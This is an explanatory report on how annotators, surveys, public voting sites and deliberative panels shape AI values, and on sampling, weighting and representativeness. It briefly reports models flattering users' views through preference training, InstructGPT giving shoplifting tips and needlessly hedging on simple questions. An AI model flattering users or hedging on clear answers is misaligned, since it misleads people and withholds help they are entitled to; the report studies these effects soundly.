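# Representative panels, selection by lot and reweighting in deciding whose values shape AI

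## What does it mean for contributors to an AI's values to be representative?

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge how those systems should behave, including which of two answers is better, which requests a chatbot should refuse, and how it should treat questions on which the public disagrees. These people are a tiny share of the systems' users and often differ from the rest in age, education, country or language. A group that avoids this problem is usually called "representative", meaning it is small enough to consult but can still stand for a much larger population.

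Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find that writers use "representative" to mean typical, to describe a sample that proportionately matches a population, and more loosely to suggest accuracy, coverage or inclusiveness. Survey researchers and the organisers of public panels usually mean the proportionate match. If 30% of the public has a university degree, about 30% of the group should too.

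### Where people's judgements enter an AI system

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that, without further training, the model tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful speech. Developers therefore train it again, and the dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, the people who rate, rank or write AI outputs, compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Where several annotators judge the same responses, the developer combines their verdicts, for example by majority. The developer uses these judgments, known as preference data, to train a second program, the reward model, to score any response. The developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more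 likely.

The arithmetic of the reward model shows how the make-up of the annotators can reach the finished system. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out a widely used version, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. The chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

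When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one, and a gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%. If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the gap that fits their choices is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in A's favour. If only 40% of the people the system serves prefer A, a reward model fitted to their choices would favour B by about 0.41, and training would push the system towards B instead. Real reward models learn from many comparisons over many prompts, so the effect is rarely this clean, but the mechanism is the same.

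Human judgement also enters through an AI constitution, a written list of principles. A language model ranks responses by those principles, replacing the annotators used in RLHF, so people contribute by choosing the principles. Developers' staff usually choose them, though researchers drew them from a sample of US adults for *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

Some companies survey people about rules the companies have already written. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four possible responses to each prompt in a set. Researchers compared these rankings with those a model produced by applying the Spec, and turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec.

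Evaluation votes come from people who compare finished or nearly finished models. On LMArena, a website now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking, but they also have influence beyond it, because developers test unreleased models on the site and LMArena shares some of the data with them.

In a deliberating panel, people learn about a question and discuss it before they answer. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India considered AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The participants read briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the project.

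Preference data go more or less straight into training, whereas a survey or deliberating panel advises a company, which then decides what to do. OpenAI's staff, for example, weighed the survey results against safety policy and existing product plans, and set some proposals aside. Skew among annotators can therefore change a system without anyone choosing the change. With a survey, staff review the results before acting on them and may notice the skew, though they may also miss it.

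### From the target population to the panel

Before sampling, the organiser has to choose the target population, the people whose views the input should reflect, because no sampling method can determine it. The target for *Collective Constitutional AI* was adults in one country, and the target for the Stanford forum was the public of two. The same thousand people could match the first population and be a very poor match for the second, so anyone who claims that a panel is representative needs to say which population it represents.

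Each of the several steps between that population and the final panel leaves some people out. In *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research in the digital age, the sociologist Matthew Salganik explains the steps through a famous failure. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* tried to predict the presidential election by posting ballots to 10 million people. The roughly 2.4 million ballots that came back pointed to a clear win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide.

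The magazine's target population was the voters. Its sampling frame, the list from which it could contact people, came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. A mismatch between frame and target is called coverage error. It mattered here because people with telephones and cars in 1936 were wealthier than other voters and more likely to support Landon. Sampling frames also limit whom AI projects can reach. OpenAI's survey reached people in 19 countries but required them to read English, so it could not include anyone who reads only Swahili or Japanese. OpenAI lists this requirement among the survey's sources of selection bias. Researchers who recruit through an online platform that pays people for short tasks can reach only those who have signed up to it.

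The pool is everyone who has agreed to take part and whom the organiser could choose or count. The non-response is everyone who was invited but did not reply, which in 1936 was 76% of those sent a ballot. Landon's supporters were more likely to reply than Roosevelt's, so the pool leaned further towards Landon than the frame did. Researchers still disagree about how much of the error came from the frame and how much from non-response. *Sample representation in the social sciences* cites a 1976 paper in which Bryson rejects the usual explanation about telephones and cars and attributes the error to non-response.

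When an organiser sends no invitations, participants select themselves, as they do on LMArena. LMArena doesn't pay voters and considers this a strength, because the votes come from genuine interest. But an interest in comparing AI models also distinguishes these voters from the wider public. An open site has no list of the people who didn't take part, so it can't count refusals and compare them with replies, as an organiser who sends invitations can.

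The panel consists of the people from the pool whose views the organiser uses. Even a well-chosen panel can become less representative as members drop out, because those with less free time or less confidence in the subject may well leave first. Unequal effort has a similar effect. Participants in OpenAI's survey each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, so counting rankings instead of people would give those who reviewed the most four times the weight of those who reviewed the fewest.

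These gaps do harm only when the trait that kept people out also affects what they think. A pool with too many men, for example, still gives the right answer to any question that men and women answer alike. An organiser often cannot check whether the trait affects people's views, because the views of the missing people are unknown.

### Choosing the panel and correcting it

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Early statisticians asked for equal chances, as Chasalow and Levy recount, but the theory that developed after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman requires only that the researcher know them, because known chances can be used to weight the sample. A person who had a one-in-500 chance of selection counts for 500 people, and a person who had a one-in-1,000 chance counts for 1,000.

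The main advantage of random selection is that a large random sample will come close to the population even on traits the organiser has no data on, such as religion, temperament or attitude to risk. But this holds only if the people selected take part. Salganik's *Bit by Bit* puts non-response in commercial telephone surveys at up to 90% in some cases. At that level nobody knows the real chance that a given person ended up in the data, and Salganik concludes that probability samples in practice differ less from other samples than many researchers believe.

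A quota is a required number or share of panel members with a given characteristic, such as 51 women in a panel of 100. Quotas guarantee a match only on the characteristics they name. Matching on age and education is meant to produce a match on opinions too, but this depends on how closely those characteristics are related to opinions. Chasalow and Levy give the example of estimating the average length of people's right arms by picking people with average left arms, which works because the two lengths are so closely related. Few social characteristics predict opinions that well. Companies that sell online survey samples often recruit people through advertisements and then supply a set that matches the national population on chosen characteristics. Such a sample may be good, but it is not a probability sample.

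Sortition means choosing decision-makers or advisers by lot. If everyone has the same chance of being chosen, panels match the population on average, but a single panel may not. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that one draw could in principle produce a panel made up entirely of graduates. That is very unlikely unless the panel is tiny, but smaller imbalances are common. If half the population has a degree, about one draw in 18 for a panel of 100 will leave either graduates or non-graduates with 40 seats or fewer. Organisers therefore often combine the lot with quotas.

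Post-stratification adjusts survey results after the answers are collected. The analyst divides respondents into groups, calculates the average answer within each, and combines the averages according to each group's share of the target population. In one sample of Xbox players that researchers used to study the 2012 US election, men made up 93% of respondents but only 47% of the electorate. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of the men and 60% of the women in that sample favour a candidate. The raw total is 41.4%, and weighting men at 47% and women at 53% raises it to 50.6%. The correction is sound if everyone within a group was equally likely to respond, so that the women who answered are representative of the women who did not. Salganik doubts this for groups as broad as "women". He notes that the assumption becomes more believable as the groups become narrower, but that some groups eventually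 have hardly any respondents.

### Representative and diverse

Papers on AI often use "representative" and "diverse" interchangeably. Coyne calls a pool of annotators diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if its membership roughly matches the make-up of the population. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) gives the example of a society in which one ethnic group makes up 40% of the population and three others 20% each. A panel with 25% from each group is as diverse as possible if diversity is measured only by balance, but it is not representative because the largest group would need 40% of the seats to match its share of the population.

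The two aims differ most for small groups. A representative panel of 100 has two seats for a group that makes up 2% of the public, and a purely random draw of 100 would leave that group out about 13% of the time. Which aim suits a project depends on what the organiser wants to learn. Coyne argues that someone estimating what a community thinks should sample in proportion, while someone looking for ways an AI system might hurt people needs a wide range of annotators, because people often see harms to themselves that outsiders miss. He also considers giving a representative group some authority to make decisions.

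OpenAI calls the participants in its survey diverse, and they did come from many countries, but about a third of them lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people. The company does not claim a proportionate match, and concedes that the pool was small relative to the global population.

A panel can also match the public on every individual characteristic and still miss whole groups of people. If a panel of 100 has quotas of 50 women and 50 people over fifty, then 50 younger women and 50 older men would meet both quotas, but the panel would include no older women. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) notes that organisers generally cannot fix this with more quotas, because there are too many combinations of characteristics and their shares of the population are often unknown. It therefore tests for diversity by measuring how many distinct combinations a selection method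 tends to produce.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect random sample differs from its population by chance, which is called sampling error. Pollsters usually express it as a margin at 95% confidence, meaning that if they repeated the poll many times in the same way, about 95% of the results would fall within that margin of the true figure. The margin is largest when opinion is evenly split, and for a simple random sample of n people it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/n).

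| People in the sample | Margin, in percentage points either way |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 |
| 200 | 6.9 |
| 500 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |

If 58% of a random sample of 1,000 people would let a chatbot give medical advice, the true figure is probably between 55% and 61%. With a sample of 100, it could be between 48% and 68%, so the organiser could not be sure of a majority. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

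Each subgroup has a wider margin of error than the full sample. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for all 5,511 respondents, 4.7 for the 880 Hispanic adults and 5.5 for the 554 Black adults. The formula for a simple random sample would give the full sample a margin of 1.3 points, but sample design and weighting commonly widen it, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the American pollsters' association. In a random panel of 100, a group that makes up a tenth of the public has about ten members, and the same formula gives a margin of about 31 points for their average.

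Preference data have the same problem on a smaller scale, since often only a few annotators judge each item. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that this makes it less likely that anyone with the relevant background sees a given item, even when the pool is sound. If three annotators were drawn at random for each item, a group that makes up 10% of the pool would have no member judging 73% of the items.

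Sampling error is only the random part of a survey's error. *Bit by Bit* separates this part, variance, from bias, the systematic error that would remain however many times the survey was repeated. A larger sample reduces variance but does not by itself reduce bias. The formula for the margin of error would give 0.06 points for the *Literary Digest*'s 2.4 million ballots, but it does not apply because they were not a probability sample. AAPOR warns against quoting a margin of sampling error for any poll that people opt into. Analysts of such polls sometimes report a "credibility interval" instead, which looks like a margin of error but depends on assumptions that AAPOR describes as difficult to validate.

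## Who gives the paid feedback that trains AI systems, and does it matter who they are?

Paid annotators influence a model more directly than almost anyone else outside the company that builds it, but outsiders know little about them. The most detailed accounts date from 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper on how they had trained an early assistant. Later documents from these companies and their competitors include much less information about annotators.

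### OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It found them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. The contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, ranked its responses and carried out the main evaluations.

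For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which produced 6 to 36 pairs for training the reward model. The training data covered about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 per contractor. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so one person's judgment usually decided which response was treated as better.

Candidates first took a screening test. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank responses, and they marked the candidate's answers to delicate prompts from one to seven. They loosely applied cut-offs of 75% agreement and a mark of six. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic characteristics, so they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech, and tried to choose a team that covered a wide range.

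This test favoured people whose judgements resembled the researchers' own. On Coyne's account, that is reasonable if annotators merely stand in for designers who lack time to judge every case, but it would defeat the purpose of a project meant to learn what a wider public thinks.

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Fourteen were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a degree, and seven of those had a master's. Ten described themselves as Southeast Asian, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. Men and women were almost equal in number. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and the half of the team who did not reply may differ from those who did.

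OpenAI's annotators had a different make-up two years earlier. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the company surveyed 21 annotators and found that they came from a range of backgrounds but skewed towards White and American people. Who the annotators are depends on where the company recruits for each project, so the profile of one project is a poor guide to the next.

The InstructGPT researchers kept their team of paid labelers small so they could work closely with people who did the job full time. They accepted that the team did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

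### Anthropic's crowdworkers

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic invited US workers with the "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Its researchers had also tried general and international workers, but spot checks suggested that the quality was considerably lower. They did not study this systematically, so an informal judgement about quality excluded nearly everyone outside the United States. They later added workers from Upwork.

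The workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In one task they chose the more helpful and honest response. In a separate task they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that the variety of views would make the data as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

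Anthropic's researchers did not reject any workers for disagreeing with them. Workers and researchers turned out to agree about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so 63% is only about a quarter of the way from chance to complete agreement. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's workers held open-ended conversations and were compared with researchers rather than with one another.

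Early in the project, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. However many people supplied the rest, the data was at least as concentrated as if 31 people had contributed equally, a figure found by dividing one by the sum of the squared shares. The researchers later settled on about 30 "select" workers, half from each site. The Mechanical Turk half still produced 80% to 85% of each week's comparisons, because its members took on more work and their pay per task rewarded quick conversations. The payment method therefore affected whose judgements made up most of the data.

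Anthropic also surveyed the workers who gave it feedback. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), all of the workers lived in the United States, 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, more than 70% had a degree, and the numbers of men and women were close to equal. The survey counted each worker once, however many ratings they contributed to the training data. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can reweight its results by number of ratings to show who produced the data.

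Anthropic had the same problem with a companion project on red teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults. It recruited 324 US workers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. Only 115 completed a demographic survey, and the researchers warned that the workers might not represent the US population. They could not test whether a worker's background affected the attacks, because they had collected the data anonymously.

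### What developers have disclosed since

Chalkidis read the public documents for six families of models, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. He checked each family's documents against ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators.

| Model family | What the developer disclosed about annotators | Demographics published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | About 40 screened contractors for InstructGPT, and no further details for GPT-4 or later models | 2022 only |
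| Claude (Anthropic) | US crowdworkers in 2022, and unnamed "data work platforms" in 2024 and 2025 | 2022 only |
| Gemini (Google) | "Human raters", with attention to diversity in certain data projects | None |
| Llama (Meta) | Tests of reading, writing and knowledge of the guidelines for Llama 2, and unnamed vendors for Llama 4 | None |
| Gemma (Google) | "Human raters" | None |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Annotators who ranked responses | None |

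Some of these entries are weaker than they look. Google's statement about diversity mentions gender presentation, age and ethnicity, but Chalkidis could not tell whether it covers preference data. Meta may have tested only the people who wrote sample answers, not those who made the roughly 1.4 million comparisons it collected for Llama 2. Developers give so little detail on selection that outsiders also cannot tell how far specialists in subjects such as medicine or law have replaced general crowdworkers.

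*STAR* (2024), a study of red teaming, shows that projects can publish more about their participants. It reports their ethnicity, gender, age, religion and disability status. All lived in the United States, for what the study calls logistical reasons. About 55% were White, 24% Black, 13% Hispanic and 7% Asian, and people could choose more than one category. But public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics, as Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) note in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add that outsiders usually cannot see how long an annotator had been working or what they had read beforehand, and sometimes cannot tell which ratings came from the same person.

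Developers have moved part of this work from people to models. Those who use an AI constitution need fewer human ratings of harmful content. OpenAI mixed machine-made comparisons into the data for GPT-4's reward model to reduce invented claims. Meta wrote that models had generated most of Llama 3's training data, and it combined material from human vendors with synthetic data for Llama 4.

Anthropic argued that a constitution makes a model's values explicit, whereas ratings contain them only implicitly. This helps anyone who wants to know what the model learned, since a written principle is easier to examine and dispute than 160,000 comparisons. People still shape the outcome beyond choosing the principles, because the model that applies those principles learned from human text and often from earlier human feedback. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 also describe workers who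 choose between outputs, but don't give their number or background.

### PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating

Because companies publish so little, researchers who want to know whether the choice of annotators matters need data of their own.

 

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from a wide range of places. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their familiarity with language models and how they thought a model should behave. They then talked to models and scored each of several responses to the same message. A pseudonymous code links each score to the participant's profile, so an analyst can remove a group from the data, or count it twice, and see what changes, which isn't possible with Anthropic's published comparisons.

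The 1,500 participants include two samples that match the census, one for the United Kingdom and one for the United States. Researchers can compare either sample with the whole international pool. Both samples still consist of English speakers who do paid tasks online, so they may differ from their countries' populations in other ways, such as interest in technology.

The pool as a whole matches neither public. Sana and colleagues searched it for a group that came within a tenth of the US share for every category of seven characteristics, including religion, education and age. The largest group they could use had 145 members.

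PRISM steered its conversations towards subjects on which people and cultures disagree, and its creators believe it was the first dataset of human feedback to do so. The choice of subject matters because on many prompts the annotator's background should make no difference. Liu and colleagues cite a PRISM participant who asked who the president of South Africa is. One model named Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, as almost any well-informed person would. A dataset needs many questions on subjects such as abortion or religion before the make-up of its annotators can have a visible effect on the feedback.

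### Whose opinions do the trained models match?

Researchers can also look for annotators' influence in finished models. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked language models questions from high-quality US opinion polls, on subjects from abortion to automation, and compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups.

Suppose a poll question has four possible answers. The poll gives the share of Americans over 65 who chose each one, and the model assigns each one a probability. The closer the shares and probabilities are, the better the model reflects that group's views on that question.

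Santurkar and colleagues found that the models matched the groups poorly, even when they explicitly steered a model towards a particular group. Their results also supported earlier reports that some models trained on human feedback lean to the left. People aged 65 and over and widowed people were among those whose opinions the models reflected worst.

The result for older people could reflect who gave the feedback, since none of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey was over 64. It could also arise because older people may write less of the online text from which models first learn. Comparing finished models with polls cannot separate the two causes, and the comparison covers only US opinion.

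Other research is consistent with this but does not settle the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review work by Santy and colleagues, who found that datasets and models for language processing align disproportionately with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. Because that finding covers datasets and models in general, feedback training is unlikely to be the only source of the skew. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also review a study by Sap and colleagues, which found that annotators' identities and beliefs affect which texts they label as toxic. This is better evidence about annotators because it examines their labels directly rather than inferring their influence from a model's later behaviour.

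Some traits of preference data do not depend much on whom a company hires. In another study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss, Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views. Training on such preferences can produce a model that flatters liberals and conservatives alike. A more representative set of annotators would not solve this problem if they shared the same tendency.

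### What else shapes the result

The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged several influences on the model besides the contractors. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases, so the researchers' own preferences entered the data. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The model's original training text also influenced its behavior.

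Instructions can change a rating even when the annotator stays the same. During training, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. An annotator comparing the same two responses to a dangerous request could therefore follow the instructions correctly by choosing one during training and the other in the final evaluations.

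The effect of annotators' instructions appears in an example that Anthropic published. Asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, InstructGPT offered several tips, while Anthropic's model declined. OpenAI had told its annotators to favour helpfulness, and Anthropic had collected separate data on harmful responses. The companies also used different base models, so the example is not a controlled comparison, but the instructions are a more likely explanation for the difference than the annotators' nationalities.

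InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer. OpenAI's researchers suspected that asking annotators to reward humility about what the model knew had contributed to this.

Researchers disagree about how much freedom such instructions leave annotators. Sana and colleagues cite Buyl and colleagues' argument that annotators inevitably have considerable discretion over what counts as "better" or "safer". Chalkidis agrees that they have discretion but thinks guidelines and training push their choices heavily towards what the developer wants. Both can be true, since guidelines cover the cases a developer foresaw and annotators have to settle the rest. If so, annotators' backgrounds should matter most where the instructions give little detail, as they did at Anthropic.

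Working conditions may matter too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under prolonged strain, for example after long spells of reviewing distressing material, start to reward different responses. Independent variation in each person's state around a normal level would largely cancel out over many ratings, but strain that pushed a whole team in one direction would not, however representative the team was. They have not yet measured this effect and offer it as a hypothesis to test. They also note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation.

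Companies also train reward models on judgements collected elsewhere. Anthropic trained its reward models on votes from Reddit and Stack Exchange and on data from Wikipedia before training them on its crowdworkers' comparisons. Meta used public datasets from Anthropic and OpenAI to start training the reward models for Llama 2 while it collected its own data. A few dozen American crowdworkers therefore had some influence on the early stages of a competitor's system, and a demographic survey of Meta's own annotators would have missed them.

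Finally, developers choose which judgements to count and how to combine them. Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, and gave the others equal weight. OpenAI dropped ties. When several people judge the same pair, a majority vote reduces a 60–40 split to a single verdict, while a reward model trained on every vote can reflect that 40% disagreed. Coyne argues that it is better to record the proportion when the aim is to learn a community's standards, because the division of opinion is part of what the developer wants to know.

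### How much difference the choice of annotators makes

Simple arithmetic shows when a skewed pool matters. Suppose that young people supply a share w of the comparisons but make up a share v of the target population. If a proportion p of young people and a proportion q of older people prefer response A, the error from the skew is:

error = (w − v) × (p − q)

The error is large only if a group's share of the pool is far from its share of the population and its preferences are far from everyone else's. About 74% of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey were under 35. Suppose that the contractors produced data in that proportion and that under-35s make up 30% of the target population. If 55% of younger people and 45% of older people prefer A to B, the pool will favour A by 52.4% to 47.6%, while the population will favour B by 52% to 48%. An error of only 4.4 points is enough to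 reverse the majority here.

Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the difference. In the standard method that Liu and colleagues describe, the developer adds a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With a penalty of strength τ, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between the two reward scores. If τ is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either response, it would give A about 72% of the time after training on the skewed pool's preferences, but about 31% of the time after training on the population's. Real training stops short of the ideal solution and involves far more than two responses, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. They show why a small skew can matter on a closely divided question, and why a model trained on feedback may match no group's actual spread of opinion.

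For InstructGPT, OpenAI measured part of the effect of changing annotators. It divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of new annotators. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels on these two figures, apparently by mistake.) Random guessing would get 50% right, so switching to new annotators reduced the models' advantage over chance by about an eighth.

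That is a small loss, but the test was easy. The annotators in all five groups came from the same suppliers and worked to the same instructions. Contractors also marked only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for moral judgement. Most of the rest were tasks such as writing a story or summarising a text, where people from different backgrounds can often agree on the better answer. The figure therefore measures how well a reward model carries over from one group to a similar one on mostly uncontroversial tasks, and it probably understates the difference that a very different group would make on contested ones.

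Sana and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of who gives the feedback, by training the same models on different subsets of PRISM's participants. Models trained on a quota-matched panel or on the US census-matched sample followed principles chosen by a representative US panel better than models trained on all participants. But PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so changing the participants also changed the conversations the models learned from.

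## What goes wrong when contributors choose themselves?

Companies choose the annotators they pay, but much other feedback comes from people who choose to take part. Volunteers write training data, visitors to public websites vote on which chatbot is better, and customers click the rating buttons inside a product. These people may hold different views from those who stay away, and a few of them may contribute so much that the result mostly reflects their views. Simple arithmetic can correct unequal contributions if the records show who contributed what. The views of people who stayed away are much harder to recover, because the data doesn't include them.

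### A few people do much of the work

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open alternative to the private data behind commercial chatbots. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote messages, labelled them and ranked replies (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). They completed over 625,000 tasks, about 46 each on average, but a small number of "power users" supplied a significant share of the data. The project gave volunteers points for tasks and ranked them on daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards, which probably encouraged the keenest volunteers to do even more. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents the values and interests of its most active contributors.

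The most active contributor can contribute far more than the average one. In Community Notes, volunteers on the social network X add context to posts and rate one another's notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that one account has written 33,186 notes. The account appears to be automated and mostly flags scams, so it may well be useful, but anyone who treated each note as a separate opinion would count it as thousands of people.

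Public comparison sites publish less about their voters than about their models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the site, now called LMArena, had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, though a minority of users could have cast most of them. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese.

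A similar site for comparing AI-generated 3D models has published more data. *3D Arena* (2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. Only 3.7% of users cast more than 50 votes, which the paper interprets as broad engagement rather than domination by "super voters". The published figures do not establish this, because those roughly 300 people must have cast at least 12% of all votes and could have cast about 65%. To settle the question, the site would need to publish the share of votes cast by its most active users.

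LMArena, a free website where people vote on AI responses, shares some of its data with developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that training on this data significantly raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark. It also estimated that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 62.8% of the site's data. Training on this data can therefore build the preferences of the site's most frequent voters into the largest developers' products.

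Polis, an online tool for public consultations, limits what heavy participants can do. People write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. Each person gets one vote per statement, so nobody can inflate a tally. But in an open conversation, the people who stay longest can still write more of the statements. They also vote on statements that casual visitors never reach, so the tallies for those statements come mostly from the most committed participants.

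Paying people does not remove the inequality in how much they contribute. The 3,603 annotators hired for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) completed a median of 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249. But an organiser who pays can limit each person's contributions and knows who made them. Outsiders know much less about the people who use the rating buttons in commercial chatbots. To study ChatGPT's feedback features in 2023, *Constraining Participation* (2024) had to advertise a survey and screen people on a recruitment platform to find some who had sent feedback.

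### Counting each person once

The correction gives each person the same total weight, so if someone has cast n votes, each counts as 1/n. This is the same as averaging each person's votes first and then averaging across people.

Suppose that 100 people vote on whether a chatbot should give short or long answers. Five enthusiasts cast 200 votes each and the other 95 people cast 10 each, so the enthusiasts cast 51% of the 1,950 votes. If 80% of the enthusiasts' votes and 40% of everyone else's favour short answers, short answers win with 60.5% of the vote. If each person counted equally, short answers would get only 42% and long answers would win.

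Developers can apply the same weights when they train a model, by making each comparison from a prolific user count for less. *InitGen* (2026) describes a related method for an assistant that learns from users' clicks. The most active users supplied more clicks and so had a disproportionate influence on training. When the developers added a weight that reduced the imbalance between more and less active groups, the share of suggestions that users clicked rose from 1.06% to 1.12%. Most of the gain came from people who had previously responded less. This suggests that the unweighted data had served less active users worse, though a higher click rate doesn't prove that the system reflects its users' views better.

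Equal weights give someone who clicked once in a hurry as much influence as someone who made 200 careful comparisons. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) suggests that open sites attract some apathetic voters, who come for free access to the models and choose more or less at random. Random votes move every result towards a tie. If 60% of careful voters prefer a model and a fifth of all votes are random, the model will receive 58% of the votes. Votes from people trying to promote a particular model distort results more, because they all favour the same model.

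Counting people equally doesn't make them equally attentive either. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes training on users' side-by-side choices, simulates two groups. The larger, with 60% of users, has an average attentiveness of 0.2, and the smaller has 0.8. If attentiveness is the chance that a choice reflects a real comparison, and everyone makes the same number of choices, the smaller group supplies 73% of the real comparisons. The numbers are invented, but an organiser who counted only clicks would not see this imbalance.

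The method also requires a record of which contributions came from the same person. An open site that doesn't require an account may have no such record, and a person with ten accounts would be weighted as ten people.

### Who turns up

Equal weights would not have changed who volunteered for OpenAssistant. The organisers advertised a survey on the project's Discord server, an online chat space, and 270 of the 13,500 volunteers (about 2%) answered. Of these, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to all the volunteers, though perhaps a better one to those who wrote most of the data.

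Publicity also affected who contributed. English dominated the dataset because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of programmers, and Spanish came second because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning promoted the project.

Under OpenAssistant's guidelines, volunteers were supposed to rank replies by how well the replies followed the rules, not by personal belief. Their opinions may therefore have affected the choice of subjects more than the rankings, since they wrote their own prompts. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that giving people a random Wikipedia page as a topic could reduce the bias.

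Much larger projects attract a similar crowd. In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad and colleagues, *Nature*, 2018), visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. The experiment gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The participants who gave details about themselves were mostly men, mostly college-educated and mostly in their twenties and thirties. Gender, age and education made only small differences to people's choices, which suggests that the skew on those traits did little harm. But the researchers could not test the effect of whatever had brought people to the site, such as an interest in technology, because they had no data on people who hadn't visited.

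Interest in technology is a particular problem when the subject is AI. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide the rules for AI systems. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some of the teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with greater support for the way AI models behave. An online pool could therefore approve a rule that a more sceptical public would reject. Most of the teams also struggled to recruit people with little access to digital technology.

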